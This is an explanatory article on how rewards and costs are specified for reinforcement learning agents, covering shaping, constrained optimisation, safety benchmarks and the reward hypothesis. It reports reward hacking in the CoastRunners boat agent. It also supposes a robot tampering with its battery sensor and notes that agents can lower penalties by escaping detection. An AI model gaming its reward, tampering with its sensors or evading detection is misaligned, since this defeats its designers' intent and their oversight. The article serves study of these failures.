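# How reward is specified for agents, and what changes when agents generate their own rewards

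## Policy, reward, cost and the boundary of the agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect a high total reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each step or each attempt. Nobody shows the agent which actions are correct. Instead, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Researchers have used this method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and the language models behind chatbots.

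In most engineered systems, the reward comes from outside the learner, for example from a game's score, a person's rating of an answer, or a program that compares the answer with a key. In other cases, some part of the agent produces the reward. This happens in animals, in exploring robots whose reward grows when their predictions fail, and in language models that grade their own answers. Sorting rewards into "external" and "internal" is too coarse because "internal" covers several different things, and telling them apart requires a little formal background.

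### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function r(s, a), the rule that computes the reward;
- a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

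The "Markov" assumption is that the state contains everything from the past that matters for what comes next. Real systems often break this assumption; a robot's camera, for example, cannot see around corners. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, lists memory, recurrent networks and estimates of the hidden state as ways to handle this.

At each time step t, the agent is in state Sₜ and takes action Aₜ. It then receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁, and the cycle repeats. Some tasks end, as a game does, while others, such as cooling a data centre, continue indefinitely.

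Suppose a robot delivers parcels in an office building. It has two states, high charge and low charge, and three actions: deliver, wait and recharge. Each delivered parcel brings a reward of +1. If the battery runs flat in a corridor and a person has to carry the robot back, the reward is −3. Everything else brings 0.

The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. For the parcel robot, a table with a few entries would be enough, but in most current systems the policy is a neural network. A language model can also be treated as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next word, or fragment of a word, as the action.

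What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones counted for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a parcel delivered on the third step from now adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return. A parcel delivered on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, whereas the undiscounted sum would be infinite. If γ is near 0, the agent is short-sighted and almost only the next reward counts, while a γ near 1 gives distant rewards almost full weight.

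The value function V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. In practice the agent does not know these values and has to learn estimates of them. The part that holds the estimates is often called the critic.

Much of the confusion about agents with "their own" rewards comes from mixing up reward and value. The reward is the number the agent receives now, while the value is a prediction of future rewards. The parcel robot gets a reward of 0 for plugging in at the charger, but plugging in can still have a high value because a full battery lets the robot deliver parcels later.

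### Two ways to learn from a reward

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions b available in the new state s′, and the step size α (alpha) controls how far a single experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the new estimate of the return (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) minus the old estimate.

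Suppose α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. At low charge, the robot's current estimates are 1.6 for deliver and 1.4 for recharge, and at high charge its best action has an estimate of 6. If the robot always chose the action with the highest estimate, it would deliver again at low charge. But a Q-learning agent usually takes a random action now and then to explore, and this time it randomly picks recharge. The reward is 0 and the new state is high charge. The fresh guess is then 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is 4.0 higher than the old estimate, so the new estimate for recharge is 1.4 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.8.

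That is enough to exceed 1.6, so the next time its battery is low, the robot will head for the charger, although going there has never earned it any reward. The whole correction came from the estimated value of the next state. Even though each estimate is updated from another estimate, in a finite problem like this one they converge to the values of the best possible policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

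Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without needing a table of values to read the best action from. The agent acts for a while, say for one whole delivery round, and the algorithm then shifts the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the actions it took more probable, by an amount proportional to the return that followed. Most versions first subtract a baseline from the return, such as the average return of recent rounds, and the difference is called the advantage. If the average is 3, a round that returned 5 has an advantage of +2 and its actions become more likely, while a round that returned 1 has an advantage of −2 and its actions become less likely. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. Many systems use a critic to supply the baseline.

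Both methods use the reward only as a number. The calculations are the same whether r comes from a parcel counter, an annoyed office worker or a circuit inside the robot, so the theory explains little about where rewards come from.

### Two meanings of "cost"

In the first and older meaning, a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Control engineers minimise costs, while reinforcement learning researchers maximise rewards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) states that if r = −c at every step, the expected discounted sum of costs J(π) equals −V(π), so the policy that minimises one maximises the other. For example, a robot that incurs a cost of 1 for every step in a maze has the same best route as one that gets a reward of −1 per step. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves the equivalence for every objective that is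 linear in the sequence of stepwise costs, including total, discounted and long-run average cost.

According to the same paper, people tend to design costs and rewards differently, even though the mathematics is identical. Engineers' costs usually measure something physical, such as time, energy or distance. Rewards have their background in animal training, so designers are tempted to make up numbers that push the robot towards behaviour they already have in mind.

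The second meaning of cost is a separate number that has to stay within a limit. The agent then has two signals, a reward r and a cost c, and must maximise the expected return while keeping the expected sum of costs within a budget d. This problem is usually called a constrained Markov decision process.

The parcel robot may behave differently depending on whether collisions are penalized in the reward or treated as a cost with a budget. Suppose each parcel earns +1 and a collision with a person earns −5. A reckless route that delivers six more parcels but causes one more collision then earns 1 more in total, and a good learning algorithm will find it. If collisions are instead a cost with a budget, no number of extra parcels can justify exceeding the budget. But as long as the robot stays within it, a collision doesn't count against the robot at all.

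### Where the agent ends

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, one for the agent and one for the environment. An arrow for the action runs from the agent to the environment, and arrows for the state and the reward run back. The diagram is decades old and still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes a loop in which the environment responds to each action with a reward.

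The diagram separates the agent from its environment by control rather than by physical boundaries such as skin or casing. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and an animal's muscles. This makes the diagram an odd picture of a physical machine, since the parcel robot carries its own battery gauge and an animal carries its own sense of taste. The computation of the reward also belongs to the environment, because it defines the task, and a learner that could set its reward to any number would have no task left. The agent may know exactly how the reward works but cannot alter it, just as a chess player knows what counts as checkmate but cannot change the rule.

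This still leaves a choice about where to draw the boundary. A driver's actions could be described as turns at junctions, pressure on the pedals or twitches of the leg muscles, and each description puts the boundary in a different place. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) shows that the optimal values depend on this choice. If a fixed filter strips the colour from a robot's camera images, for example, an analyst who treats the filter as part of the environment will compute the best that a colour-blind robot can do, while one who treats it as part of the agent may get a higher figure. Many existing algorithms, though, behave the same way wherever the analyst draws the boundary, provided that the form of the function they learn stays fixed. So redrawing the boundary on paper does not by itself change what a learner does. To do that, one has to change which parts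 of the machine the learning algorithm adjusts or which parts the agent's actions can reach.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take up the complaint that the formalism describes the environment at length but has no formal theory of the agent. For the question of reward, the most useful repair is an older one. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call the two-box picture of agent and environment "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate it to animals. They divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world around the animal, and an internal environment, which is the systems inside the animal but outside the learner. The internal environment takes in sensations, turns them into a state and a reward signal for the learner, and turns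 the learner's decisions into movements.

On this view, a piece of fruit is an object in the external environment. The reward, in the technical sense, is the signal that the animal's nervous system produces when the animal eats the fruit, and its strength depends on how hungry the animal is. A pat on the head works the same way. All of an animal's reward signals therefore arise inside the animal.

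(One word in their diagram can mislead. It labels the source of the reward the "critic", an established usage, and reserves "adaptive critic" for the trained part that predicts future reward. That second part is what most researchers now mean by a critic, and it sits inside the learner.)

Singh and colleagues stress that their refinement leaves the mathematics of reinforcement learning unchanged. It shows that the learner is only part of the animal, so the reward computation can be inside the animal but outside the learner. This distinction makes at least one long-running dispute much weaker. *Can Intrinsic Rewards Save RL?*, a personal blog post from 2025, objects that no living thing has direct access to the world. A brain receives nerve impulses and has to infer everything else, including whether something good has happened, so the reward should belong to the agent. This seems right about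 where reward is computed, and the redrawn diagram already places that computation inside the animal. But the textbook convention is about control. It holds that the learner cannot set its reward at will, and the argument from inference does not contradict this.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) defines the reward function as a map from the agent's history and latest action to a single number, which can come from either the environment or the agent. It also adopts the reward hypothesis, the assumption that one such number can capture all of an agent's goals. Hamidi and Deacon count that assumption among their three dogmas.

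Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that a reward in the environment lets researchers compare agents fairly, since all of them face the same measure. If each agent has its own internal reward, researchers lose that comparison, but whoever builds the environment no longer has to design a reward, and the agent may find the signal easier to interpret.

### What "internal reward" can mean

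Mathewson also asks where the reward comes from in Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. "The environment" is a correct answer if the question is where the reward is computed, because the code for it is part of the simulated environment. Mathewson's own answer, also correct, is about who defined the reward. It came from the people who wrote that code, who decided that a longer balancing time was better and turned that judgement into a number.

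Calling a reward internal may mean that a part of the animal or machine computes it. In that sense, all animal rewards are internal, and so is a reward computed by any chip that an engineer attaches to a robot.

Intrinsic motivation may instead be defined in terms of information. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 survey, defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. Novelty fits this definition because calling something new involves comparing it with what came before. The survey's everyday example is two students who do the same mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

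Or the claim may be about who or what determined the reward function. An engineer determined the parcel robot's reward, and evolution determined the rewards that animals are born with. An agent that wrote its own reward function would have an internal reward in a much stronger sense than the robot or the animals do.

A reward can be internal to an agent in one respect and external in another, depending on where it is computed, what information it uses and who designed it. If a camera on the parcel robot counts deliveries and an on-board chip converts the count into a reward, the reward is computed inside the robot, but it uses information about the outside world and an engineer designed it. If a server in another building collects the robot's prediction errors and sends back a bonus for large ones, the reward is computed outside the robot, but the information comes from the robot's own predictions.

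Singh and colleagues use animals to show that where a reward signal arises does not distinguish "intrinsic" motivation, the kind behind play and curiosity, from "extrinsic" motivation, such as working for food. Their example comes from a 1950 paper by the psychologist Harry Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without being given anything in return. The reward signals behind this arose inside the monkeys, but so do the signals that follow food. The kind of information involved does not cleanly distinguish the two either, because the appeal of the puzzle depended partly on the puzzle, an external object, and the appeal of food depends partly on an empty stomach. From a computer search for reward functions that serve an agent well, they conclude that the difference is one of degree, with some rewarded activities contributing to evolutionary success more directly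 than others. This conflicts with the survey's definition, which distinguishes the two by the kind of information a reward uses. The literature has no agreed meaning of "intrinsic reward", so readers have to check which one an author intends.

Learned values can also be confused with rewards. An animal that has often heard a bell before dinner comes to find the bell itself rewarding, which psychologists call secondary reward. Secondary reward also arises inside the animal and guides behaviour much as a reward would, but in reinforcement learning terms it is a value, a learned prediction of the rewards that evolution built in. Singh and colleagues warn against equating it with an intrinsic reward.

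### Four questions, and a robot that watches its battery

One can replace the question of whether a reward is internal with four narrower ones: who chose the reward function, where it is computed, what information it uses, and whether the agent's learning can change it.

The last of these does not follow from the other three. A rule on a chip inside a robot may be fixed, and a rule on a distant server may change every day if the server retrains it on the robot's behaviour.

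A thermostat compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off by a fixed rule. A robot could make a similar comparison but send the result to a learning algorithm as a reward. In this robot, a circuit reads the battery, calculates how many percentage points the charge is below 70 per cent, and divides that number by −10. The reward is −2 at 50 per cent charge and 0 at 70 per cent or above.

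An engineer chose this function, both the formula and the figure of 70, and that choice determines what the robot will learn. It is a bad choice here because the best policy is to stay on the charger forever, which earns the maximum reward of 0 on every step. To get any parcels delivered, the engineer has to add a reward for delivering them.

The computation takes place on board, in a circuit that the learning algorithm does not train. In Singh and colleagues' terms, the circuit belongs to the internal environment, which is inside the machine but outside the learner. It uses only one number, which describes the robot's own condition. It has no access to the robot's predictions or policy, so this is a very limited kind of internal reward.

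Learning changes this robot's policy, and therefore the rewards it later receives, as well as its estimates of future reward. The formula and the set point stay the same because the updates don't apply to them.

*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a working design of this type, a navigation agent with a "motivational gate" that monitors internal variables such as battery level and mission time. The gate produces a signal that grows with the deficit, and this signal adds a cost term that depends on the agent's state. The paper compares the arrangement to the negative feedback that keeps a body's condition steady, and it too treats the gate as part of an "internal environment".

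For the battery-watching robot, the answer to the fourth question depends on its body as much as on its software. If it has an arm that can reach the sensor's wire, it may eventually find, by trial and error, a movement that makes the gauge read 70 per cent regardless of the battery's actual charge. The engineer's formula would be unchanged, and the robot would collect its 0 on every step until the battery went flat.

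## A boat race and a robot with safety limits: rewards and costs written by hand

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race motorboats around a course. In 2016 OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games and trained a reinforcement learning agent to play it. The agent's reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward progress around the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats.

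OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way on the track. Its score was still about 20 per cent higher on average than human players' scores, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

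OpenAI had used the score because it assumed that a high score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The score was a reasonable choice because the game already computed it and a person trying to win will usually hit targets on the way. More generally, OpenAI explains that it is often hard to capture exactly what an agent should do, so designers use something imperfect that is easy to measure.

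Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward function. The game's makers wrote the scoring rule, OpenAI chose to use it as a reward, and the game program computed it from the targets hit. Nothing the agent learned could change the rule, so a reward can be hacked even when it is external and fixed.

OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, giving them a little human feedback, or training them on many similar games so that they could infer what a racing game normally rewards. It noted that in this last approach, an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that doing so hardly matters where the stakes are higher.

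A simpler repair would be to give a reward of 1 for crossing the finish line and 0 otherwise. But a boat steering at random may never get there. Until it does, every attempt returns 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for ranking the attempts.

### Rewards along the way

Reward shaping means adding smaller rewards on the way to the goal. DeepMind (2020) describes CoastRunners as an example, in which a shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to going in circles. This does not quite fit OpenAI's account, in which the agent was rewarded only for hitting targets, with no separate reward for finishing. Shaping rewards can still change the best policy, but there is a way to add them that avoids this.

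In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proposed to start from a potential function Φ(s), which gives every state a number for how promising it looks. For a boat, it could be higher the closer the boat is to the finish. On each move from a state s to a state s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays when it moves back. Over three steps, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

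[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel (the sum "telescopes") because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, equally discounted, with a minus sign. If the task goes on forever and Φ is bounded, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that when the starting state is random, the shift is minus the average potential of the starting states.

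Suppose a boat starts at buoy X, which has potential 0, and can move to buoy Y, which has potential 10. From Y it can either return to X or cross the finish line, which gives a reward of 20 and ends the race. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the potential at the finish be 0. Moving from X to Y then gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The move back happens one step later, so its reward is discounted to 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the round trip adds up to 0. Moving to Y and then finishing gives 9 + 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 18, the same as without shaping.

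Now suppose the designer keeps the bonus of 9 for reaching Y from X but drops the penalty for going back. Finishing is worth 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 27. Shuttling between the buoys forever is worth 9 + 0.81 × 9 + 0.81² × 9 + …, or about 47, so the best policy is now to never finish.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that potential-based shaping can give an agent a positive reward at every step of a loop. For example, if every state in an endless task has a potential of −10 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step earns −9 + 10 = +1, whether or not it is part of a loop. Looping brings no advantage, though, because every policy earns the same total from shaping.

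A designer who gives the highest potential Φ to a dead end will not change which policy is best, though the agent may take much longer to find that policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this distinction between the optimal policy and the speed of learning. The guarantee that the best policy stays the same is also a reason to let another model guess the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) does this with a network that handles both images and text, and keeps improving the potential during training. The guarantee still holds because a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko extends it to potentials that change over time.

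If episodes can end, the potential must be zero in every state where they end, a condition designers can easily miss. Suppose the boat could also run aground next to Y, and the designer gave this final state a potential of 30. Running aground would then be worth 9 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 30 − 10) = 24.3, more than the 18 for finishing, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract the 30.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse result: if a designer knows nothing about the environment or its original reward, potential-based shaping is essentially the only kind of bonus guaranteed not to change the best policies. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves them unchanged. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method was meant to convert any bonus into a potential-based one, but researchers showed in 2022 that the conversion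 can change the best policy. They instead proposed gradually shrinking the bonus to zero by the end of training.

### Costs with a limit

Shaping preserves a goal that the designer has already written down correctly. It doesn't help a designer who wants two things, such as fast deliveries and few collisions, and has to decide how many parcels a collision is worth. A constrained Markov decision process replaces that decision with a budget d. The agent maximises its expected return J_r(π) while keeping its expected total cost J_c(π) within d.

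OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains how an algorithm can enforce such a budget, with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car's collision rate is within that limit.

The standard way to do this uses the Lagrangian, a device from the theory of optimisation that turns a limit into a price:

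L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Here λ (lambda), which is never negative, is the weight of the penalty. For any given λ, the term λd is a constant, so the agent only has to maximise the ordinary reward r − λc, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can do that. Meanwhile a second rule adjusts the weight, with a small step size η (eta):

λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d))

The weight goes up when the cost is over the limit and down when the cost is under it, but never below zero.

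Suppose the parcel robot has two policies. On a fast round it earns a reward of 10 and bumps into things 4 times on average. On a slow round it earns 6 and bumps into things once. The limit is an average of 2 bumps per round. Always going fast would break the limit. Always going slowly would stay under it, but the robot can earn more by choosing between the two policies at random before each round. If it goes fast with probability p, the expected number of bumps is 1 + 3p, which reaches 2 when p = 1/3. The expected reward is then 6 + 4/3, or about 7.33, the highest possible within the limit.

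No fixed penalty makes this mixture score higher than every alternative. With a penalty weight of λ, a fast round scores 10 − 4λ and a slow one scores 6 − λ. The fast policy scores higher when λ is below 4/3, and the slow policy scores higher when λ is above it. At exactly 4/3, both score about 4.67, and so does every mixture of the two, including those that break the limit.

The best attainable reward can still be calculated from the weight of 4/3. At that weight, the highest value of r − λc is 4.67, and adding λd = 4/3 × 2 = 2.67 gives 7.33, the reward of the best mixture. Any other weight gives a higher sum. This match between the lowest sum and the best attainable reward is called a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites it as the reason that training on r − λc while updating λ converges to the optimal policy, given unlimited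 data.

During training, the robot ends up alternating between the two policies. Suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the robot always switches to whichever policy currently scores higher. It goes fast for seven rounds, and λ rises by 0.2 each round until it reaches 1.4. Then it goes slowly for one round and λ drops to 1.3, where the fast policy scores higher again. From then on, the robot repeats a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones. Over the cycle, the average cost is 2 and the average reward is 7.33, the same as for the best mixture. But an engineer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets either the fast one, which exceeds the cost limit, or the slow one, which is more cautious than the limit requires.

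Real training runs swing in a similar way. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) traces the problem to the update rule, which adds up past violations and so reacts late. It borrows a remedy from control engineering, making the penalty also depend on the size of the current violation and on how fast the cost is changing. This damped the swings considerably, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) that both the classical rule and the improved version still oscillate and often break the limit, and that their own controller cuts violations by up to 74 per cent.

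A limit on expected cost also permits outcomes a designer may not want. In the best mixture, one round in three still has 4 bumps on average, which is probably fine if the bumps scuff furniture but not if they cause injuries. Designers can instead limit the probability of a high total cost, the average cost of the worst cases, or the expected cost in every state. All of these limits apply only to what the cost signal registers, so if a penalty depends on detection, an agent can also lower it by escaping detection.

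### Two benchmarks, seven years apart

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the Safety Gym paper, gives two reasons for preferring limits to fixed penalties. First, a designer can't work out in advance which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a penalty works at the end of training, the agent may have been unsafe during training.

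"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tested existing algorithms on 18 simulated obstacle courses. Three robots (a simple one that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker called Doggo) each had to reach a place, press the correct button or push a box to a target. Each pairing of robot and task had two courses, one with more hazards than the other, and the layout was randomized for every episode. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step added a cost of 1, and the expected total cost per episode was limited to 25. The walker trained for 100 million steps and the other robots for 10 million, with three runs per course.

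The baseline was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. It ignored the costs. With a Lagrangian penalty added, PPO had about 3 per cent of the baseline's excess cost but only 24 per cent of its return. TRPO, an older relative of PPO, did somewhat better with the same kind of penalty, with under 2 per cent of the excess cost and 33 per cent of the return. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method that works out a new penalty at each update, kept 78 per cent of the return but also 59 per cent of the excess cost. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found constrained policy optimisation better than Lagrangian methods.

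The averages obscure a complete failure on the walker's courses, where PPO with the Lagrangian penalty earned 0.0 of the baseline return. The robot could learn to walk without safety constraints, and simpler robots could learn to avoid hazards, but the walker couldn't learn to do both with this algorithm. Training wasn't safe either, since the Lagrangian version of PPO still incurred costs at about a quarter of the baseline's rate over the whole of training. Ray and colleagues see this as a basic limitation of methods that neither store past experience nor model their environment, because such methods have to keep running into hazards to learn about them.

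*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark to 54 environments and 16 algorithms. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) then moved the simulation onto graphics processors, which made it up to 200 times faster and allowed much longer tests. The tests used eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with 500 million training steps and ten runs each, and kept the limit of 25. The tasks include walking under a low ceiling and walking on six legs while keeping some of them off the ground.

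Their study directly compares a fixed penalty with a learned one. For some of the methods, the table shows how many of the eight tasks at each level ended up within the limit. The last column shows how many of the 24 combinations of task and level gave a method the highest reward among those that ended up within the limit.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Best safe reward |
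|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Learned penalty weight | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| P3O | Penalty that rises after violations | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Bounds cost in each policy update | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 |

The fixed penalty worked at the easiest level but failed at most tasks as the hazards got worse, which Ray and colleagues would have predicted. The learned weight was by far the most reliable, but it rarely gave the best reward. This may be partly due to tuning. On one task, changing a general PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the learned-weight method's reward from at most 34 to about 81, which was higher than that of FOCOPS. No method was best on every task. When the agents had to learn from camera images, none of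 the tested methods learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the limit for the learned-weight method. Lowering it from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The parcel robot shows why we should expect something like this, since its best attainable reward rises steadily from 6 to 10 as the limit rises from 1 to 4, then stays at 10.

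Safety Gym, the older study, used three runs throughout, and a finding from CRAX casts some doubt on its results. With three runs per task, the margin of error on a final score in CRAX was about 40 per cent of the average. On two tasks, the three runs happened to agree so closely that the result looked more certain than it did after twenty. Safety Gym's large differences, averaged over 18 courses, are probably still reliable, but the smaller differences between algorithms may not be.

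A more basic objection is that a designer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty cost, so constraints only move the problem. Ray and colleagues accept that cost functions can be wrong, but argue that "don'ts" should carry over between tasks better than "dos". A reward for assembling one product is little use for assembling another, while a rule against hitting people applies to both.

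### Is one number enough?

If designers need a separate cost to get the behaviour they want, a single reward may not be enough to express every goal. Richard Sutton took the opposite view in his 2004 reward hypothesis, which states that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number. In their 2021 paper "Reward is enough", David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further and proposed that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward. They also wrote that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, different trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

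Silver and colleagues treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. They preferred a scalar reward (a single number rather than a list of them) because it was more general. Peter Vamplew and colleagues disputed this preference in their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021).

The parcel robot example supports the critics on one point. A weighted combination of reward and cost is a single number, and no choice of weights singles out the best mixture. No other scalar reward can do so either, because the expected return of a mixture is always the average of the returns of its parts, so it can never be higher than both.

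Two sets of theorems make the dispute more precise. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, using only a reward. The reward must be Markov, meaning it can depend on the current step but not on what happened earlier. Alice could define the task by listing the policies she finds acceptable. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), a reward expresses this kind of task if every acceptable policy has a higher value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. Alice could also rank policies, or rank whole sequences of states and actions. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these three kinds of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

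For example, suppose a robot passes junction A and then junction B on every round, whichever way it turns, and Alice wants it to turn left at exactly one of them. A policy's value is a number for its turn at A plus a number for its turn at B, so the values of left-right and right-left have the same total as those of left-left and right-right. The two acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice picks. Another of the paper's examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which.

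Whether a suitable reward exists sometimes depends on how strict Alice is. If she only needs turning right twice to score worse than the other three policies, a reward of 1 for each left turn works, since left-left scores 2, the two mixed policies score 1 and right-right scores 0. But if she wants the three acceptable policies to score equally, any reward that does this also gives right-right the same score.

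Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined by a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, no reward could express some of the tasks. The more the acceptable policies differed from one another, the fewer tasks were expressible. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it requires Alice to know the environment. Even if a task is expressible in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

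In CoastRunners, a reward of 1 at the finish line, with γ below 1 so that finishing earlier is worth more, expresses "finish quickly". The theorems are about whether a suitable reward exists, so they don't explain the boat's failure. OpenAI's difficulty was in choosing the right reward.

The junction problem is also easy to solve if the robot's state at B includes a record of its turn at A, because Alice can then reward it for turning the other way. This suggests that the limits found by Abel and colleagues come more from missing memory than from using a single number as the reward.

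Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out to find exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. Their theorem has five conditions:

- completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good;
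- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- independence: if A is at least as good as B, this doesn't change when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery C;
- continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B;
- temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the experience.

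The first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The fifth is new, and it removes the need for memory. A Markov reward can reproduce the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold, provided that the discount factor may vary from step to step. Alice's junction task fails the fifth condition because a left turn at A reverses which turn is better at B. A discount factor from 0 to 1 can weaken a preference but can't reverse it.

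Limits on cost violate independence, as the parcel robot shows. Its limit is 2, so the slow policy is acceptable and the fast one is not, which makes slow better than fast. Mixing each policy half and half with staying parked, which has no reward and no cost, reverses that ranking. The fast mixture has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, and the slow mixture has a reward of 3 and a cost of 0.5. Both are within the limit, so the fast mixture is better. Limits on cost also violate continuity. The best mixture of slow and fast is better than the slow policy, but its cost is already at the limit. Adding even a tiny extra share of fast rounds makes it unacceptable, so no mixture of it with the fast policy is exactly as good as the slow policy.

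How to interpret this result depends on whether the conditions are requirements of reason or just convenient assumptions. Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal. Hamidi and Deacon draw the opposite lesson. They argue that an animal's body has lethal limits, so some of its needs are minimum conditions it must meet, and no scalar reward maximised in expectation can represent a goal of that kind. Having several drives is not itself a problem for the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine hunger and thirst into one number.

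Designers can express more with several reward numbers than with one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that, apart from degenerate cases, every set of deterministic policies can be picked out by a multidimensional reward. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra expressiveness always requires breaking at least one of the conditions.

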